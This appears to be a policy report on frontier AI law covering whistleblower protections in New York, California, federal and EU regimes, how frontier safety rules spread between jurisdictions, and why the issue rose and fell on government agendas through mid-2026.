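The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dated 27 March, included whistleblower protections in section 1422. The section covered employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. They could report an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm to the developer or the attorney general, whether or not the company was breaking a law. A company that retaliated would owe the employee up to $10,000 for each violation. Later versions of SB 1047 covered a similar list of people and also addressed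 dangers that break no law.

Lawmakers removed the whistleblower clause before they passed the bill. They amended it on 3 June and again on 9 June, and passed it on 12 June, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. Both houses passed the second amended version, which has no section on employees. Cooley attributes the removal to Governor Hochul's rewrite of March 2026, but the clause was already gone by then, so neither her negotiators nor the lobbying that followed the bill's passage can explain its absence.

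Bores said the section was dropped because his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in it, MultiState reports. That explanation is convenient for a sponsor trying to shorten a contested bill, so it is worth checking against the Labor Law.

#### Does New York's general law cover it?

New York expanded the relevant statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, from 26 January 2022. Before that it was extremely narrow, according to Pospis Law's *Proposed Amendments to New York’s Whistleblower Law Pass Senate and Assembly* (2021). It now protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, or who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers contractors. LawAI singles out both features as advantages over California's general law.

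So Bores was right about the two gaps that mattered most in 2024. Section 740 is even broader than his RAISE clause in one respect, because it can apply to a serious danger to a single person. The RAISE clause would have protected only warnings about critical harm.

The deleted clause was better for employees in other ways. It let them go straight to the attorney general, whereas Section 740 generally requires them to try to tell their employer before going to a public body. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists exceptions, such as when the employee reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence, or already knows about the problem and will not correct it. The deleted clause also named unpaid advisers and corporate officers, whose position under the general law is less certain.

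RAISE's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, apparently thought section 740 needed changes. Three weeks after introducing RAISE, he and four colleagues proposed the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* (2025), which would have rewritten the section's rules on retaliation against current and former employees. That bill concerned all employers, so it is weak evidence about AI companies in particular.

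#### The second chance

New York could have restored the protection when it adopted California's text. Hochul's proposed rewrite followed SB 53 almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), but the final act still has no employee section.

The structure of California's statute may explain this second omission. SB 53 puts its transparency rules in the Business and Professions Code and its whistleblower rules in the Labor Code. The chapter amendment in the New York State Senate's records replaces one article of New York's General Business Law and closely follows the business part of SB 53, including its separate section on loss of equity. A drafter could have copied all of California's business chapter without including the whistleblower rules. Neither Cooley nor MultiState reports a stated reason for the omission, and Bores's argument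 about existing law would still have applied.

The omission matters less in New York than it would have in California, because New York's general whistleblower law was already stronger. From January 2027, employees will also be able to report violations of the RAISE Act under section 740. Illinois instead wrote whistleblower protection into its frontier act.

### The federal bill

On 15 May 2025, a year after the dispute at OpenAI, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with three Democrats and two other Republicans as co-sponsors. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) cites the industry's restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as the reason for the bill.

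The bill would protect current and former staff who report violations of law, or a failure to respond to a substantial danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, writes that it would also cover independent contractors, and that whistleblowers would need only to act in good faith, without proving that anyone broke the law. On all these points it is closer to the vetoed California bill than to the signed one.

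Someone who suffered retaliation would file a complaint with the Department of Labor and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, according to Congress.wiki's summary of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away, a rule that addresses exit agreements more directly than SB 53 does.

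The bill has bipartisan sponsors and, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the backing of 22 whistleblower and AI groups. But the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which Grassley does not chair. In July 2026, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* listed no hearing or vote there. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

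A different federal bill could also weaken existing protection. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a broad preemption statute might remove California's whistleblower clause without replacing it.

### The European route

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, before legislators were addressing frontier AI. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and national laws put it into effect. Article 87 of the *EU AI Act* extends the directive to reports of breaches of the Act, without creating a separate system for AI companies.

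The directive protects a wide range of people, including contractors, the self-employed, job applicants and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It can also protect someone who goes public, for instance after the authorities fail to act on a report. Like California's general law, it covers breaches of law. But the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so many of the dangers that break no law in the United States would be breaches in Europe.

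The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool before 2 August 2026, when the directive began to cover breaches of the AI Act. Until then, the office could offer staff confidentiality but no automatic legal protection against retaliation, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office's enforcement powers also began on 2 August.

The tool is open to people professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It has three months, or six in exceptional cases, to report what it has done. California's statute sets deadlines for the company's updates to an employee but none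 for the attorney general's.

The Code of Practice adds little on whistleblowing. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include telling staff each year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks.

### A contractor and a missing test result

A self-employed biologist under contract to Cedar, the hypothetical company that has all of SB 53's duties, finds that Cedar's model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Cedar releases the model with a transparency report in which it omits her result and says its tests found no serious concern. She wants to tell a regulator.

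Cedar has probably broken California law. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It can redact details to protect public safety, but it must normally describe and justify the redaction.

A salaried colleague who knew about the result could therefore report Cedar with legal protection, whatever their job. The biologist would have no protection under SB 53 or section 1102.5 because she is not an employee. She could still contact the attorney general, but Cedar could end her contract in response. LawAI suggests that a court might treat a contractor as an employee if she has worked full-time for one company over a long period, but the biologist could not be sure of that when deciding whether to report.

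If she did the same work in New York, section 740 would probably protect her. She would not have to tell Cedar first if she reasonably believed that her supervisor already knew and would not correct the report. In an EU country she could use the AI Office's tool, and the directive would protect her from retaliation.

| Regime | Does it protect her? | Where could she report? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
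| SB 1047, late version | Yes | Attorney general or Labor Commissioner | Vetoed |
| SB 53 and California's general law | No, unless a court treats her as an employee | Attorney general, without protection | Employees only |
| RAISE Act, first version | Yes | Cedar or the attorney general | Lawmakers removed the clause |
| New York's section 740 | Probably | Cedar, then a public body | She may have to tell Cedar first |
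| Federal bill | Yes | Federal authorities | Still in committee in July 2026 |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | AI Office or a national authority | Depends on a working connection to the EU |

The answer changes if her client is Birch, the invented start-up with only the lighter duties. Birch does not have to publish its risk assessments, so leaving out her result does not break California's rules unless Birch also makes a misleading statement. Without such a statement, an employee outside the safety team would have no violation to report. A covered employee could still report the danger itself. In New York, the biologist could too.

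## Did governments copy one another or draw on the same people?

Diffusion happens when one government copies another's law. Two governments can also end up with similar laws without diffusion, either because both drew on the same adviser or document or because each faced the same problem and reached the same answer alone.

California's SB 53 describes an AI model as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" (quoted from AGORA's copy), and the EU AI Act uses almost the same words. Both follow a definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, revised in 2023, so the similarity is not evidence that California copied the EU.

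### How researchers look for copying

Most statistical work on the question uses event history analysis, which the political scientists Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry applied in 1990 to the spread of state lotteries. The analyst makes a row of data for every state in every year until that state adopts the policy, and then estimates an equation such as this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bX + cN

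Here p is the chance that a state without the policy adopts it in a given year. X stands for the state's own traits, such as its income or the party in power. N is the number of its peers that already have the policy, and most studies define peers as bordering states. The analyst estimates a, b and c from past data. If c is clearly above zero, a state is more likely to adopt the policy when more of its peers have, even after accounting for its own traits.

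Suppose c is 0.7 and a state with no adopting peers has a 2 per cent chance of adopting in a given year. Each adopting peer roughly doubles the odds, so the chance rises to about 4 per cent with one adopting peer and nearly 8 per cent with two. Berry and Berry found this kind of peer effect for lotteries, along with internal causes such as weak state finances. But if two neighbouring states adopt a year apart in response to the same news, the equation may wrongly attribute the second adoption to the first.

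Three laws are too few for this method. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, lists only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted frontier AI laws by October. Counting each state once a year from January 2025 until it adopts a law gives 98 rows of data, 50 for 2025 and 48 for 2026, with three adoptions. A typical study of one policy has hundreds of rows and two or three dozen adoptions, according to Matthews and Boehmke.

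The usual measure of peers, N, would also give a wrong answer because it counts only bordering states. California, New York and Illinois don't border one another, so N was zero each time one of them passed its law. The equation would show no sign of diffusion, although New York's act repeats whole pages of California's.

The equation also could not separate influence from the states' own traits. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 state AI bills and found two profiles among the most active states: Democratic-leaning states with younger populations, and high-income states with Democratic governors. All three states with frontier laws fit both profiles, but so do Maryland, New Jersey and Washington, which have no such law.

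Treating each provision as a separate policy, a technique called pooling, would add little independent data because legislators adopted these provisions in bundles. Thirty provisions in three laws would still amount to about three decisions.

Comparing the wording of bills is a more direct approach. Software can score how much a sentence in one bill would have to change to match one in another. Long shared passages are unlikely to be coincidence, but they don't show which text came first or whether both were copied from a third.

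Dates, drafts and testimony can supply that evidence. Researchers also ask policymakers directly. In a 2016 study that Matthews and Boehmke review, Nicholson-Crotty and Carley surveyed legislators and agency officials about which states they looked to on energy policy. Their answers pointed to channels such as conferences and shared energy markets. Most of the pairings they named helped predict adoption, even after the researchers controlled for shared borders and ideology.

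### What studies of AI bills found

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), from the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, is the largest text comparison of AI bills so far. It covers 1,804 bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 1,564 state and 240 federal. It compares each with three model bills, which are templates that an outside group writes for legislators to adapt. One reportedly came from Workday, a human resources software company. The others came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and from ALEC, a conservative network of state legislators.

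The software split each text into sentences and ignored any shorter than ten words. It counted a bill as highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80 per cent or more against the bill. Twelve bills were highly similar to the Lawyers' Committee template, nine to Workday's and four to ALEC's. That is at most 25 bills, or about 1.4 per cent of the sample, because some may have matched more than one template.

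To check their method, the researchers compared their results with a journalist's 2024 investigation, which had linked six state bills to the Workday template. The results mostly matched, though the software excluded one of the six, from Connecticut, and found another in Oklahoma. But the study looked for copies of only three templates, so it would miss borrowing between states unless the shared text also came from one of those templates.

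Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, analysed the full text of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. It found that legislators reintroduced their own state's bills in later sessions and introduced duplicates within one session, and that bills in different states used similar rhetoric. Reuse of text across both states and sessions, the pattern that would best fit one state learning from another's earlier bill, was limited.

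Some of this repetition is ordinary legislative procedure. New York's legislature, for example, passed the RAISE Act as two matching bills, S. 6953-B in the Senate and A. 6453-B in the Assembly. A program that counts identical texts would find a perfect match between the two bills, even though neither shows one government influencing another.

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, reports that states rarely copied from one another and that most of the copying was in definitions. Like Kim, it used more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025, so it probably draws on the same data and adds little independent support.

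These studies cover AI bills of every kind, and frontier safety bills are a tiny part of the total. The largest groups in the ACLU and Brown sample were bills on synthetic content, such as deepfakes, with 542, and bills on AI task forces, with 531. Timing is a bigger limitation, because the sample ends in April 2025, before SB 53 included a safety framework, and Kim finished the dissertation in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed the act. New York's rewrite came later still, in January 2026. A low average rate of copying before these laws doesn't rule out heavy copying afterwards.

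The finding about definitions is more useful, because a frontier law's definitions largely determine which models and developers it covers. A legislature that copies California's definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" also copies its compute threshold and revenue test.

### Counting shared provisions

The table below makes a simple comparison of six texts with SB 53. It marks ten provisions as present or absent in each text and counts how often each of the six matches SB 53. A match means that both texts have a provision or that both lack it.

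| Provision | SB 53 | SB 1047 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU Act and Code | Seoul pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Written safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guaranteed publication, at least redacted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Incident reports to government by a deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
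| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control as a named risk | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal penalties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compulsory outside audit or evaluation | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on release at unacceptable risk | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory shutdown ability | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
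| **Matches with SB 53** | 10 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law are closest to SB 53 in the count, and the first version of the RAISE Act is further away. This fits the documents, which show New York's rules becoming more like California's between June 2025 and March 2026.

The scores in the middle mean less. SB 53 has seven of the ten provisions, so a bill containing all ten would score seven regardless of where its text came from. The EU rules and the first RAISE Act both score seven, but neither could have copied the signed SB 53 because both were finished before it. SB 1047 scores six and is the ancestor of SB 53, so resemblance does not show which text influenced the other. Two of the four matches between the Seoul pledges and SB 53 are provisions that neither text contains.

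Some entries also depend on judgement. CSIS treats publication as common to all nine schemes it compared, but under the EU Code the public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary, so the table has "No". The CSIS reading would raise Europe's score to eight. The compute row also doesn't show that the EU and American thresholds differ tenfold.

Coders can also misread a law or work from an old draft. CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, lists Illinois's usual deadline for reporting incidents as 15 days, while the state's Senate Republicans give 72 hours in their summary, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

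### What the wording reveals

Wording can distinguish cases that the count cannot. California's act opens by declaring that the state is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research". The bill that rewrote New York's act, New York State Senate (2026), makes the same declaration about New York. The bill also lists "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among AI's likely benefits, a more obvious example for legislators in California than in New York.

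New York's bill opens with ten findings, each with a counterpart among the sixteen in California's SB 53. New York left out the findings on whistleblowers and smaller developers, and the two that credit California's expert group. Among its few changes, New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" ten topics, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. In the borrowed section on reporting, New York kept its own 72-hour deadline. MultiState likewise found that the rewrite preserved several provisions from the bill that lawmakers had approved.

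The Illinois bills drew on both California and New York. One version repeats, almost word for word, California's finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks. New York had dropped that finding, so the Illinois drafters probably took it directly from California. Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026) used the title of California's act and proposed a public computing resource called ILCompute, a counterpart to CalCompute. SB 315, the bill that became law, combines the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 with New York's 72-hour deadline.

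There is also direct testimony of copying, from Davis Wright Tremaine on New York's amendments and from Illinois's Senate Republicans and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* on SB 315. Copying between California, New York and Illinois is therefore well established. It is harder to establish where the shared ideas came from before SB 53, and why Europe and American states arrived at such similar lists.

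### A Brussels effect?

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread without anyone forcing other countries to adopt them. Bradford gives five conditions for this. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce rules and a willingness to set strict ones. It must regulate something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical to make one version for Europe and another for everyone else. Companies then follow the EU rule everywhere, which is the *de facto* effect. Having already paid to comply, they may also want other governments to adopt the rule, which contributes to a *de jure* effect in foreign law.

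Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the theory to AI in a 2022 report for GovAI. They expected parts of the EU's planned regulation to produce both effects, and thought the *de facto* effect was especially likely among large American companies selling high-risk systems. The draft of the AI Act they analyzed did not yet have developed rules on frontier models, so events since then are a fair test of how far their argument extends.

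Companies have behaved partly as the theory predicts. OpenAI, for example, wrote one governance framework to serve both the EU Code and California's statute. Training separate models for Europe and the United States would be extremely expensive, so safeguards built into a model for one market are likely to reach the other. But much of what these laws require is paperwork, which is easier to vary by jurisdiction. A company can send the AI Office an unredacted framework and publish a shorter document elsewhere.

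There is little evidence of a *de jure* effect. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat developers as meeting one of its central requirements if they agreed to be bound by safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. An American legislator plainly had the European rules in mind, but the provision is not in the law that Illinois enacted.

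The enacted state laws keep the American compute threshold but leave out Europe's power to designate smaller models and its concern with large-scale manipulation. CSIS argues that if any document led the way, it was Biden's executive order. California added safety frameworks to SB 53 in July 2025, the same month the Commission published the final Code. The bill's drafters could have read earlier drafts of the Code, but SB 1047 had contained most of the same provisions in 2024.

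### California's lead

In his signing statement for SB 53, quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, Newsom claimed a role for California in shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders" while there were no federal rules. The political scientist David Vogel had earlier named this kind of influence the "California effect", after the spread of the state's car emission standards. Pham and colleagues note that scholars expect it to recur with AI.

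Some other supporters of the account helped shape California's approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, describes the act as the inspiration for the frameworks in New York and Illinois. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also co-wrote the expert report behind the act, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led that expert group, was in the writing group for *Trust but Verify*. The claim is right about the two states' texts, though Singer and Cuéllar are not disinterested sources.

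The size of the states' markets gives the argument some force. Dougherty, who described the Illinois law as part of a "state-driven national standard", reported lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois together account for roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that, with New York aligned, developers were not facing the conflicting state rules that advocates of federal preemption had predicted.

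Bills introduced before September 2025 could not have followed California's act, which did not yet exist, though their sponsors could have learned from SB 1047's defeat. By that July, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) was already comparing bills on transparency for frontier developers from California, New York and Michigan, and New York's legislature had passed its bill in June. The Michigan bill, sponsored by Sarah Lightner, a Republican, is an exception to the pattern that Denford and colleagues found, in which states with older, poorer populations, including Michigan, tend to have few AI bills.

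CSIS thinks the final text of SB 53 then produced a "lock-in effect", in which New York's bill and the pending Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards it. SB 53 also requires California's technology department to consider international standards when it recommends changes to the act's definitions, and to align with a federal definition where that suits the act's purposes. The Californian experts had advised this kind of harmonisation to spare developers a patchwork of rules (Bommasani and colleagues).

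The pattern may be reaching Congress. CSIS reports that the draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has the same core elements as the state bills, along with a model for independent verification bodies that Virginia and Connecticut recently enacted. Matthews and Boehmke cite a study by Karch and Rosenthal which found that members of Congress from states with a policy drive sponsorship of national bills on it, although their influence fades at later stages. Obernolte fits that finding, and Trahan's state has a similar bill pending, but two sponsors are only an illustration.

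### Shared experts

Laura Caroli, the CSIS comparison's lead author, rejects the Brussels effect as the main explanation. She argues that the European, American and voluntary schemes evolved together between autumn 2023 and 2025 through "parallel cross-pollinating processes" involving many of the same people. She now advises the Socialists and Democrats group in the European Parliament, so she knows the European side well.

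Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, began chairing a working group on the EU Code soon after Newsom vetoed the bill. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report by Newsom's experts. The overlap extends beyond these two examples from CSIS. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2022 report on the Brussels effect, was also a vice chair for the Code, and Newsom's experts listed him and Bengio among the reviewers of their draft. Marta Ziosi was a vice chair for the Code before she contributed to the Carnegie report on SB 53.

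CSIS also reports that important state lawmakers coordinated and that many of the same civil society groups worked on both the Code and the state bills. It does not name the lawmakers or describe what they agreed on, so the wording of the bills remains better evidence of contact between legislatures.

Shared membership shows only that ideas could have travelled. A stronger test is whether the same expert obtained the same result in different places. Bengio backed proposals for compulsory outside checks in both places, but only Europe kept them. The experts helped to put the same proposal before both governments, but they did not decide whether it was kept.

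That makes Caroli's account strongest for the common list of ideas and weaker for the differences between laws. Published documents could also explain the common ideas. Companies' frameworks had been public since September 2023, and any legislator could read them without meeting an expert. SB 53 describes such frameworks as existing industry practice. A few standard provisions can be explained without a shared expert. CSIS notes that 72 hours is already a familiar deadline for reporting data breaches and cyberattacks, so SB 1047's drafters had an obvious precedent.

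### Funders and companies

Shared funding may be a related explanation. CSIS says some of the groups active on both sides of the Atlantic received money from the same philanthropic sources, but it names neither the groups nor the funders. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists three sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In California, sponsors are outside groups that promote a bill. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, and Illinois lawmakers later amended their bill partly to answer the Secure AI Project's concerns. This is good evidence that one network of advocates carried proposals from bill to bill.

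People also move between the institutions involved. According to the contributor notes in *Trust but Verify*, Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, has joined OpenAI. Two other writers moved to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Another, Michael Chen, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires. Such moves are common in a small field, and most came after the writers had finished their work, but they make it harder to treat advocates, companies and regulators as separate sources of opinion.

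Shared funding does not show that the funder chose the policy. A foundation may give to groups that already agree with it, and those groups might have asked for the same laws if they had a different donor. Better evidence would be a provision that appeared after a grant and that the recipient had not supported before it.

The evidence of industry influence is clearer. CSIS observes that the state bills tended to lose their most controversial provisions as they advanced. Only a few firms can build frontier models, so the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, commented in most of these processes. Hearing the same objections from these firms could lead legislators to write similar laws even if they never read each other's bills.

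The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* described SB 53 as the end of a years-long lobbying battle, and the San Francisco Public Press reported that lobbying had weakened it. Neither establishes who asked for each change. Official lobbying records would only partly help. Companies that lobby in California report the bills they worked on and their total spending each quarter, but the filings don't have to show a company's position, the changes it wanted, or how much it spent on each bill.

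Illinois's audit requirement is the main problem for the theory that industry opposition alone determines which provisions last. However, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, so it could still be true that provisions last when the leading firms can accept them. That claim is harder to test, because almost any law that passes would fit it.

### Britain, which has not legislated

Every example so far involves a government that adopted something. Britain is a useful comparison because it had most of the same influences and still has no frontier AI statute. It hosted the first AI Safety Summit, announced the Seoul pledges with South Korea, and has an AI Security Institute that tests leading models. GovAI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Ziosi worked, are based there. Britain also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs.

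A law also had political support. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and after it won the election that July, the King's Speech repeated the aim more cautiously. No bill followed, and in February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed one to stay aligned with the Trump administration.

Shared experts, willing advocates and contact with the same companies were therefore not enough to produce a statute. Britain's lack of one also counts against a strong form of the Brussels effect in legislation, since the EU is its largest trading partner. It is weaker evidence against California's influence, because New York and Illinois could copy text written for an American state legislature, while British drafters would have had to adapt it to a different legal system and a national regulator.

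Britain's case alone is not enough to tell which missing factor mattered. Britain could get information about models through voluntary access, so it had less to gain from a statute than New York, which had no testing institute. If ministers feared that companies would prefer countries with lighter rules, they also had a reason to wait. And Britain may be free-riding, since its users can benefit from safeguards that developers build to satisfy Europe. Free-riding is a form of diffusion, but it produces no similar text to compare.

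## What put frontier AI safety on the agenda, and what took it off?

Britain may lack a frontier AI statute partly because of timing. Political scientists who study agenda-setting ask why officials take up a problem in one year and ignore it in another. Official interest in the dangers of frontier AI rose in 2023, fell in Washington in 2025 and rose again from April 2026.

### How issues get attention

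John Kingdon interviewed more than 240 people who worked on federal policy, mostly in health and transport, for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that three "streams" run through government largely independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials think they should act on. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups refine for years, often before anyone has a use for them. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying, changes of administration and the public mood.

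A change in problems or politics opens a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity to join problems, politics and policy proposals. Kingdon called the people who use these windows policy entrepreneurs, and he thought they usually already had a solution and were looking for a problem to attach it to. He also thought that most proposals die early, and that those that survive tend to be technically feasible and tolerable to politicians and the public.

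Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium to explain why a policy can barely change for decades and then change drastically. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their later book, gives nuclear power as an example. In 1955 Americans expected atomic electricity to be almost free, but two decades later they thought it dangerous and somehow devious. A small circle of specialists can run a policy for as long as outsiders view it favourably. Once that view changes, other committees, courts and levels of government claim a role, and advocates who lost in one place can try another that is more sympathetic. The book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), found that dramatic changes usually came with more government attention or with the arrival of an institution that had not dealt with the issue before. An essay in *Essays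 on Policy Dynamics* attributes both stability and sudden change to the same institutions, run by people who can think about only a limited amount at once.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined "focusing event" narrowly enough to test. The event had to be sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, and officials and the public had to learn of it at about the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes changed policy more than hurricanes did, largely because seismologists and engineers were organised and had proposals ready, while no such group existed for hurricanes.

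### 2023: attention without a disaster

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by AI researchers and industry executives, that called for a six-month pause in developing the largest language models. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI was also openly asking governments to license powerful models, according to CSIS, while EU negotiators rushed to fit such models into the AI Act. Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

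Birkland's definition doesn't cover this, because a popular product is not a disaster and nobody had been hurt. The pressure came from a demonstration that anyone could try and from warnings by experts. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion and debate articles in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Of the 318 that mentioned AI, 74 were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of those, companies 15 and politicians 14. This fits Kingdon's idea that specialists work on an issue before politicians do, but it can't show who influenced the government, because editors choose what to print.

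The same paper cites research on English-language news which found that coverage of generative AI jumps with both technical breakthroughs and policy debates. Policymaking therefore causes some of the media attention, and a scholar who explains a summit by the headlines it generated has reversed cause and effect.

Experts also disagreed about what the problem was. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors responded to the pause letter by calling for action on concrete, present risks. Those writing frontier rules mostly took the other side, which is one reason the rules apply to only a few developers.

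### 2025: Washington turns to the race with China

On 20 January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors questioned whether strong models needed so many of its chips.

France hosted the next summit in February and named it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation".

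DeepSeek gave officials a competing worry, losing to China, but it doesn't explain the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, six months before DeepSeek released R1, and the election was enough to bring it about. DeepSeek probably made it harder to defend a return to the earlier safety agenda.

Officials kept using the word "security" after they dropped "safety." CSIS counted 55 uses of "security" in the action plan, which also called for the government to be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks from frontier models. That wording allowed officials to return to frontier AI safety in 2026.

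Interest also held up outside Washington, where the RAISE Act, the EU Code and SB 53 all advanced in 2025. Baumgartner and Jones would expect something like this, because in their theory advocates who lose in one place move to another. The dates only partly fit that theory. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when Biden's order was in force and Washington was still receptive to frontier safety rules. Congress was not passing a frontier law then either, which better explains why the fight began in Sacramento. New York's RAISE Act, introduced in March 2025, fits the theory more easily.

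### 2026: Mythos and the June order

In April 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model led the White House to consider, for the first time under this administration, reviewing models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but refused hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing from the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* cites fears for American competitiveness. Trump signed an order in private on 2 June. BGR calls it a scaled-back version of the May draft, while Lennett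 (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical. The two sources may be comparing different drafts, since one earlier outline had a longer review period.

Most of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, concerns defence against hacking. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies would find software flaws and coordinate patches. It directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until 1 August to set up a classified testing process and a voluntary framework for developers.

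Under the framework a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to a covered model, on agreed terms for confidentiality and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that will have the model early.

The text counts the 30 days of access back from a model's release to the trusted partners, and it sets no period for a model released directly to the public. Many summaries, including Morrison Foerster's, describe the requirement as 30 days of access before deployment. An official later told reporters that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

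The word "safety" does not appear in the order, which also omits biological weapons and loss of control. The administration had returned to the part of frontier risk it could treat as cyber defence. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was good news that Trump had "finally acknowledged AI poses a real ..." but bad news that the order was voluntary, according to California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*.

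Ten days later, on 12 June, the government did use compulsion. It issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Officials had no law written for the purpose, so they used export law.

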